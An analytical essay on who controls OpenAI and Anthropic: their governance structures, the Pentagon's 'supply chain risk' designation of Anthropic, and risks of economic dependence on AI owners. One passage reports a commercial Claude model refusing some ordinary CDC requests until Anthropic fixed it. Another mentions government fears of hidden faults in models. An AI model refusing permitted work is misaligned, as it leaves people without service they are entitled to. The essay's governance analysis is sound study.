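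On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI credited the change to discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

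OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to the company's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Although it holds a minority of the shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, because it owns a special class of stock.

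The attorneys general obtained further conditions. Bonta's are in a memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' returns and consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of its board.

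When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were overseeing themselves. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance". It agreed to move a second director off the company's board within a year, and in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board with only an observer's seat at the company. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to put the mission first, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

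The Foundation's shares also give it a financial reason to avoid restraining the company. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she also thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that another critic, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control illusory because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try once to impose its judgement, in 2023, but failed.

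Bonta's memorandum also allows the Foundation to give up its special stock. The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change that removed its sole right to appoint directors. He would then have time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, alleging they "stole a charity" to enrich themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring.

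On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Gold and Delouya report that the jury found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Musk announced an appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a separate antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still undecided.

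The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk was also a poor representative of the public, since he owned a competitor and had once tried to control OpenAI himself. But as a founder and donor, he was able to take his case to a jury. American law generally leaves it to attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose, so a ChatGPT user with the same complaint could probably have done no more than write to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

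### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, came from OpenAI, and Dario had written most of OpenAI's charter. After Altman's dismissal, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. According to Time, he told them it could not.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, oversees Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would at first appoint one of five directors, rising in stages to three. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the board had seven seats and the trust could appoint and remove the directors in four of them, according to Stokel-Walker. The trust cannot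 dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could choose directors who would.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the trustees now choose new members in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

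Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raised more than $107 billion including private sales, and was worth about $1.5 trillion. The buyers got very little control over the company. Its prospectus gives 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters to a single share owned by Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder on these matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the prospectus's warning that ordinary shareholders cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

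The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that after the listing each founder holds about 3.2 per cent of these shares, a holding that carries 1.6 per cent of the total vote. If all seven vote the same way, they have 50.1 plus 11.2 per cent, or about 61 per cent of the vote.

Zuckerberg has a similar share of the votes at Meta, through stock that carries ten votes a share, but he holds it alone. No trust appoints Meta's directors, so he can choose the whole board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholders for years when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. An Anthropic founder would have to persuade three colleagues before resisting shareholders in the same way, and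 the trust could still appoint directors who disagreed with the founders.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board may not be secure. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a republished press account, reports that the trust freely elects three directors, shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. According to the same account, the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on it, under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules on independence. If the account of the seventh seat is right, the trust can count on only three of the four votes needed to dismiss a chief executive.

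| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | The Foundation's board chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, possibly with the founders' consent for one seat; the founders can decide the rest |
| Choosing the overseers | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors, in consultation with the company |
| Releasing a model | The chief executive decides, but the Foundation's safety committee can halt it | The prospectus names nobody with the final say |
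| The overseers' financial stake | The Foundation owns 26 per cent | The trustees have none |

Israel's assurance to investors seems too strong for the trust as it now stands. If trustees replaced several directors to remove Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and investors could support them. If the trustees can never remove him this way, Israel was right, but the trust is a weaker check than the company suggests.

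### Five per cent for the public

In October 2026, a month before the listing, Anthropic proposed putting 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. This stake would be worth $75 billion if the company were valued at $1.5 trillion. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund could give money to nonprofits, pay it directly to particular groups of people, or help workers affected by AI. It could receive another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above an undisclosed level. The fund, the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together direct about a fifth of the company's shares to public purposes.

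The pledge is generous, but it gives the public hardly any power. Anthropic would own the fund outright, shareholders still had to approve it, and the board would decide whether to make the later additions. Musk suggested on X that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Recipients could then decide what to do with the money, but they would have little say over Anthropic, because 5 per cent of the ordinary shares carries only about 2.5 per cent of the vote. Even a fund that citizens controlled would need more votes than that to change what the company does.

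### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff are better placed than the public to know what a company is doing, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they have a lot of power when they act together. Individual employees have little. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

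The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

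Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reason to control sensitive information, and an employee who leaks it may do harm. But the researchers' complaint raises a problem even if OpenAI applied its policy honestly, because the company wrote the policy, decided that they had broken it and fired them. They can still go to court, although California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, rather than to outside groups like METR.

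By Pettit's eyeball test, an OpenAI researcher who is unhappy with a safety decision now has good reason to be careful, at least until it is clear what the three did wrong. Well-paid researchers can find other jobs. The public loses more, because it relies on them to speak up about things it cannot see.

Mass resignation gives staff more power, but only when nearly all of them agree, and in 2023 they used that power to help the chief executive. They may also lose it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

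### Whether a mission gives anyone else control

OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that their structures check the people who run them. People outside management can replace most or all of the directors. The law requires those directors to consider the public, and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release even if it would earn billions. These checks do not depend on whether Altman or Amodei is a good man. The companies can add that "all of humanity" cannot elect a board, and that societies often leave difficult decisions to judges and central bankers because they can resist pressure.

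Much of this is right. A Meta executive who wanted to release an unsafe model would need to convince Zuckerberg, while one at OpenAI would need to convince Kolter's committee as well as the chief executive. Lovett would also give OpenAI credit for its promise to ignore profits in safety decisions. That promise is fairly definite, because a court could look for evidence that directors had discussed money.

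A duty to benefit humanity is much less definite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, about what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei listed choices that had cost it money, such as delaying a powerful model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and quarrelling with the Pentagon. Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals and a new safety policy that drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed were expensive. Directors could defend almost everything on both lists as good for humanity in the long run, so the duty did little to determine the company's choices.

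Amodei's list is evidence that the people who run Anthropic care about its mission. A republican will want to know what happens if they stop caring, or if they care but are mistaken. Suppose the company develops a model that could speed up the search for cancer treatments, and the directors withhold it for two years because they think it could also help someone make a biological weapon. They may be right, but neither patients who would accept the risk nor neighbours who would want a longer delay can make the directors hear their case. The directors are like Bob when he keeps Andrea's key because he has decided for himself that she is better off sober.

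Anthropic's trustees do not answer to elected bodies as central bankers do. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A president nominated him as chair and the Senate confirmed him. He had to explain himself to Congress, which could have rewritten the Federal Reserve's goals. As a trustee he may be just as wise and public-spirited, but no elected body can question him or change his instructions. The trust could remain as independent of shareholders even if a public authority appointed some of its members.

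The public cannot sue to make Anthropic's directors weigh the public benefit. Under Delaware corporation law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in that benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, the threshold was about 20,600 shares. The trust does not give the public a claim either, because it exists to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries.

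OpenAI does better here because it began as a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". But only Delaware voters can elect or remove her. A user in Nairobi or Manila is represented at OpenAI in the way that British politicians in the 1760s said Parliament "virtually" represented the American colonists, who could not vote for it.

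Even so, outsiders have clearly changed a decision about who should be in control at either company only once, by appealing to the attorneys general. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit, other organisations objected, two elected attorneys general took up the matter, and the company gave way. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object to its plans. They have less leverage over what it does with its models from week to week, although under Bonta's memorandum his office meets regularly with the company and can enforce the terms in a San Francisco court.

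In a letter published with OpenAI's May 2025 plan, Altman wrote that people around the company once thought only a trusted few should have AGI, but that it now wanted to give everyone the technology and let users make decisions about how ChatGPT behaves. This would give people more options and more room to disagree with the company. But they would still have this freedom only with OpenAI's permission, and Altman described it in the same letter as freedom "in how we let them use our tools".

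### The five questions

Whoever controls OpenAI or Anthropic decides which models the company releases, what those models refuse to do and how fast it builds more capable ones. The first two decisions directly affect users, while the pace of development could affect people who never use the products.

Shareholders can sell within seconds, and most staff can find other work in the industry. A user can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, but both companies are building more capable models, so switching does not help someone who objects to that.

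People outside management can check the executives of both companies, and two attorneys general can also check OpenAI's. The people affected by the companies' decisions cannot use most of these checks. They have to petition an official or hope a trustee agrees with them, and they have no right of appeal if they fail.

At Meta, the dominator is one person, Mark Zuckerberg. At Anthropic, it is any four founders on matters that go to a shareholder vote. On other matters it is the board, which the founders and the trust control jointly. At OpenAI, the Foundation has legal power over the company's board, and the board has legal power over Altman. But in November 2023 the investors and staff turned out to be stronger than the board. Although they had never held a vote, they were a capable team in Lovett and Pettit's sense.

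Strengthening the trust or the Foundation would restrain executives, but it would give more power to a few people who choose their own successors. Giving attorneys general a veto over releases would make an elected official responsible, but it would let two American states decide what the rest of the world may use. Adding public seats to the trust and the Foundation and giving affected people a right to challenge decisions would carry less of either risk, provided the public members could not pick their own replacements.

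## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Few outsiders can make an AI company change a policy, but a national government has more means than most. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every company that supplies the military. Officials said a private company was trying to control the armed forces, while Anthropic said the government was punishing it for disagreeing.

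### The contract and the two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

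The Pentagon already had more freedom than ordinary customers. Its version of the usage policy let it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

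In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

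Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

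Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

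Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. The department's regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

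More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "several" means at least two, refusing the government's terms would have cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement.

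### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, one in a federal court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that one company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

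Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that it concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had denied the company a hearing and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the administration. By then government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. They based their defence on a loss of trust in the company, which they attributed partly to its hostile statements in the press. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

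On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that no bad motive was necessary. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

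The majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and would therefore be manipulating its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its interpretation from a dictionary, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored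 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Federal agencies | The California court forbids agencies to carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic | Every company that deals with the military | The California court forbids it, and the government concedes it had no legal basis |
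| Designation under the "adversary" statute | The Pentagon and its suppliers, for national security systems | The California court has struck it down |
| Designation under the "any person" statute | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court reverses the ruling |

### The Pentagon's complaint

Both sides complained of domination, though neither used the vocabulary of republican philosophy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. In his risk assessment, Michael warned that the department would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On this account, a private company had dominium over the armed forces because they relied on a product whose maker could impose its own policies.

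Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued on democratic grounds that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot reasonably embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. He wrote that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war. His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while retired officers, civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic.

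The best evidence for the complaint is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander who has to make that call is like someone who must ask Pettit's doorkeeper for permission. By Lovett's standard, discretion over exceptions is also more arbitrary than a fixed prohibition, because the answer would depend on what Anthropic's executives thought at the time.

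Michael also cited a question an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The question alone worried officials, as a republican theorist would expect if officials thought the company could act on its disapproval.

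Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot read what the Pentagon asks it. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the company had no technical means of enforcing them. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He dropped this claim a week later, and government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

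The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic's training could produce a new model that refuses some tasks or, if the company were malicious, contains hidden faults. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. That description applies equally to every frontier model. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it and decides when to replace the old one, which gives it far more control over Claude than ordinary subscribers have.

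How much Anthropic could extract from the Pentagon also depended on how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could not switch immediately. According to reports in April, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. If no rival model was as capable, Mythos may have given Anthropic more power over the government than the model at issue in the dispute did.

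### Anthropic's complaint

After 27 February, Anthropic stood to lose several billion dollars, rather than just a contract, if it refused the Pentagon's terms. Such a penalty is interference in Pettit's sense, even though the company could still refuse. Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have removed that option.

Anthropic's complaint is about imperium. It argues in its petition to the full D.C. Circuit, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. That comes close to the republican definition of arbitrary power. The former officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, add that this and future administrations could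 punish any company that falls out of favour. Their argument applies whatever Hegseth intended, because his successors would inherit the power.

Katsas reasoned similarly about Anthropic, accepting its "noble intentions" but holding that the statute depends on what the company does, not why. A republican will agree that good intentions do not make power harmless, but will apply that principle to the secretary too. Even if Hegseth sincerely feared for his troops, Anthropic needed some protection against a secretary who merely wanted to silence a critic. The department's internal procedure offered little, because the official who assessed the risk had also negotiated against Anthropic.

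The two complaints also differ because Anthropic wanted to withhold a service, while the government wanted to stop third parties from dealing with Anthropic. Offering a model with limits is not in itself interference, although the ability to withdraw the model could give Anthropic power over a customer that depended on it. The government would not have needed to restrict third parties if the military had simply bought from another company.

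### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and joined a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the Pentagon would have been right to turn the company down. He imagines that a future Democratic administration depends on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and that Musk reserves the right to cancel the contract if he decides the military is fighting a war Congress has not authorised. Patel says a military cannot give a private company a kill switch on technology its operations rely on, even if the condition for using it sounds reasonable, and especially when the two distrust each other.

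Patel says he would have felt no need to write about the dispute if the Pentagon had only declined to do business with Anthropic. Instead, it threatened to destroy a private company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Some people reply that the government may set the terms because it is elected. Patel answers that being elected does not entitle a leader to anyone's help in spying on citizens or violating their rights.

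His distinction fits the republican view of private power well. A customer can escape a domineering supplier by going elsewhere, and the Pentagon can do so without harming anyone's standing in the market. Anthropic also had less power than Musk did in the example, because it could not shut off a model the Pentagon was already using. It could have stopped supplying new models, but the Pentagon could have kept running the old one while it looked for a replacement.

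The designation still in force is harder to classify. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. If the department has a good reason not to rely on Claude directly, it has much the same reason not to rely on it through a contractor. The designation is closer to choosing a supplier than to destroying one, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

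But Patel expects AI to become part of how companies build everything they sell. If Amazon's engineers write its cloud software with Claude, and the Pentagon runs on that software, Amazon would have to keep Claude out of much of its business or give up the Pentagon's work. Patel suspects many technology companies would give up the Pentagon, because its contracts bring in only a small fraction of their revenue. The same legal rule could therefore destroy an AI company in one decade and isolate the military in the next, depending on which one other firms need more.

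### Claude in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

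Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

His ignorance fits Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its model. If Anthropic cannot find out what the model did in a strike months earlier, it could hardly have vetoed the strike. It also could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits unless officials or whistleblowers told it. But the military apparently used Claude in a war just after its own leaders had called the model a threat, which suggests that it could not easily do without Claude at short notice.

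The limits would probably not have protected the children in Minab. If a person approved the strike, the limit on autonomous warfare did not apply, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans. People outside the United States could not vote on the government that might attack them or influence the terms on which Anthropic supplied that government.

### Whether a company's refusal protects citizens

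Americans had more to gain from Anthropic's refusal. Patel notes that the government can obtain without a warrant much of the data people share with banks, phone companies and email providers, but has never had enough staff to examine it all. He estimates that using AI to monitor America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming a model processed one frame from each camera every 10 seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small pieces in which a model handles data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price to fall tenfold every year, which would reduce the annual cost to about $300 million two years later.

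An administration that wanted such surveillance would need someone to supply the model. Anthropic's refusal works like that of a clerk or soldier, one of the "many hands" in Claude's constitution, and gives the company no power to watch or arrest people. If Congress abolished the company's right to refuse, companies would have less power, but citizens could become less free because the state would face one fewer obstacle.

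Anthropic's limits protect citizens only weakly, however. Citizens cannot make the company keep them, and it could drop them next year to win back the contract. The Pentagon can also turn to other suppliers. Amodei told staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", and if he was right, the Pentagon found a less demanding supplier within a few hours. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, at which point the government would not need any frontier company's permission.

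Patel still thinks the refusal was valuable because it helps establish that Americans do not accept such surveillance. Punishing Anthropic could undo this effect. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. A company that has watched Anthropic risk billions may leave such limits out of its contracts, and there would then be no refusal for the public to hear about.

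### The five questions

Anthropic could decide which tasks to train Claude to refuse and whether to sell the Pentagon its next model. The government could interfere with the company's choice of customers and its freedom to criticise officials. Mass surveillance by the government could also deter citizens from speaking and meeting freely, which are basic liberties on Pettit's list.

The Pentagon lost about six months of work and perhaps some capability by leaving Anthropic. Anthropic could give up the Pentagon as a customer, but it could not leave the government's jurisdiction without abandoning most of what it had built. Contractors had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

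The Pentagon could check Anthropic by testing its models, going to court or buying from a competitor. Anthropic could rely only on the courts, and the first court to rule suspended most of the measures 17 days after the company sued. A smaller firm might not have had the money or outside support to sue. Citizens had no direct check on either party and learned of the terms largely because the negotiations broke down in public.

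Trump and Hegseth were identifiable people with power over Anthropic, and Amodei and his colleagues had some power over the Pentagon, though less. For a citizen worried about surveillance, the state is the potential dominator. Competition among suppliers is a structure that makes surveillance easier for the state, because each company that refuses can expect another to accept.

The government could end the private veto by nationalising AI companies or compelling them to supply the military for any lawful use. But the executive branch would then judge its own conduct under laws that Congress wrote before AI could do this work. Protecting every refusal to supply the military would let company executives decide which lawful tools an elected government may have. Congress could instead pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons. These would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used,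 and citizens would not have to rely on the conscience of Amodei or Hegseth.

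## Depending on AI owners for work and income

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for software, but it had its own budget and could pay another supplier. People and governments would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon if AI did most paid work and a few companies owned it. Most people would lose the wages they live on, governments would lose the taxes on those wages, and both would rely on money from the AI companies' profits. No country had such an economy in late 2026, but some economists and AI researchers think one could develop without a coup, an AI that escapes human control, or a company that intends harm.

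### How the dependence could develop

The argument has four steps.

1. AI does most jobs more cheaply than people can, so workers gain nothing by threatening to strike or leave.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the tax that governments collect on them.
3. Governments tax AI profits instead, and people live on benefits that those taxes fund or on payments from the companies themselves.
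4. The companies can reduce or stop these payments, and the people who receive them have nothing to withhold in return.

Workers have some power today because employers need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 per cent of American output has gone to workers for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that machines could not do. AI might leave people little work to move into, because it can compete with them at almost any mental task. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to competitors that didn't, and young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take.

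An invented example illustrates the effect on taxes. A country with 20 million workers has a national income of 1,000 billion, made up of 600 billion in wages and 400 billion in profits. It taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then doubles national income, but wages fall to 200 billion and profits rise to 1,800 billion. Three AI companies receive half of those profits.

| Tax revenue (billions) | Before AI | After AI |
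|---|---|---|
| From wages | 180 | 60 |
| From the three AI companies | 0 | 180 |
| From other profits | 80 | 180 |
| Total | 260 | 420 |

The government is richer than before, but each AI company now pays as much tax as all the country's workers combined, so the finance minister has to listen if one company threatens to leave. Before AI, a worker who threatened to leave put about 9,000 of revenue at risk. If the three companies are foreign and book their profits in a tax haven, the government collects only 240 billion, less than it did before AI, and has many more people to support.

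Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. Anyone who measures freedom by actual interference may find little wrong with relative disempowerment. Republicans will compare it to living under a kindly master, who has the power to interfere even if he never uses it.

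### Carvalho's worst case

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the fourth step in the most detail. Carvalho presents it as an unlikely worst case and argues for it without equations, so the plausibility of his conclusion depends on his assumptions.

Carvalho assumes that AI comes to match people at most mental work and that robots follow with physical work. In the harshest version, the best systems also keep needing enormous spending and secret know-how, so only a few companies can build them. Governments protect these companies and exempt them from ordinary rules because governments fear falling behind China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. Finally, he assumes that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest and needed workers. Elites who no longer feared or needed anyone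 would have reason to take those concessions back.

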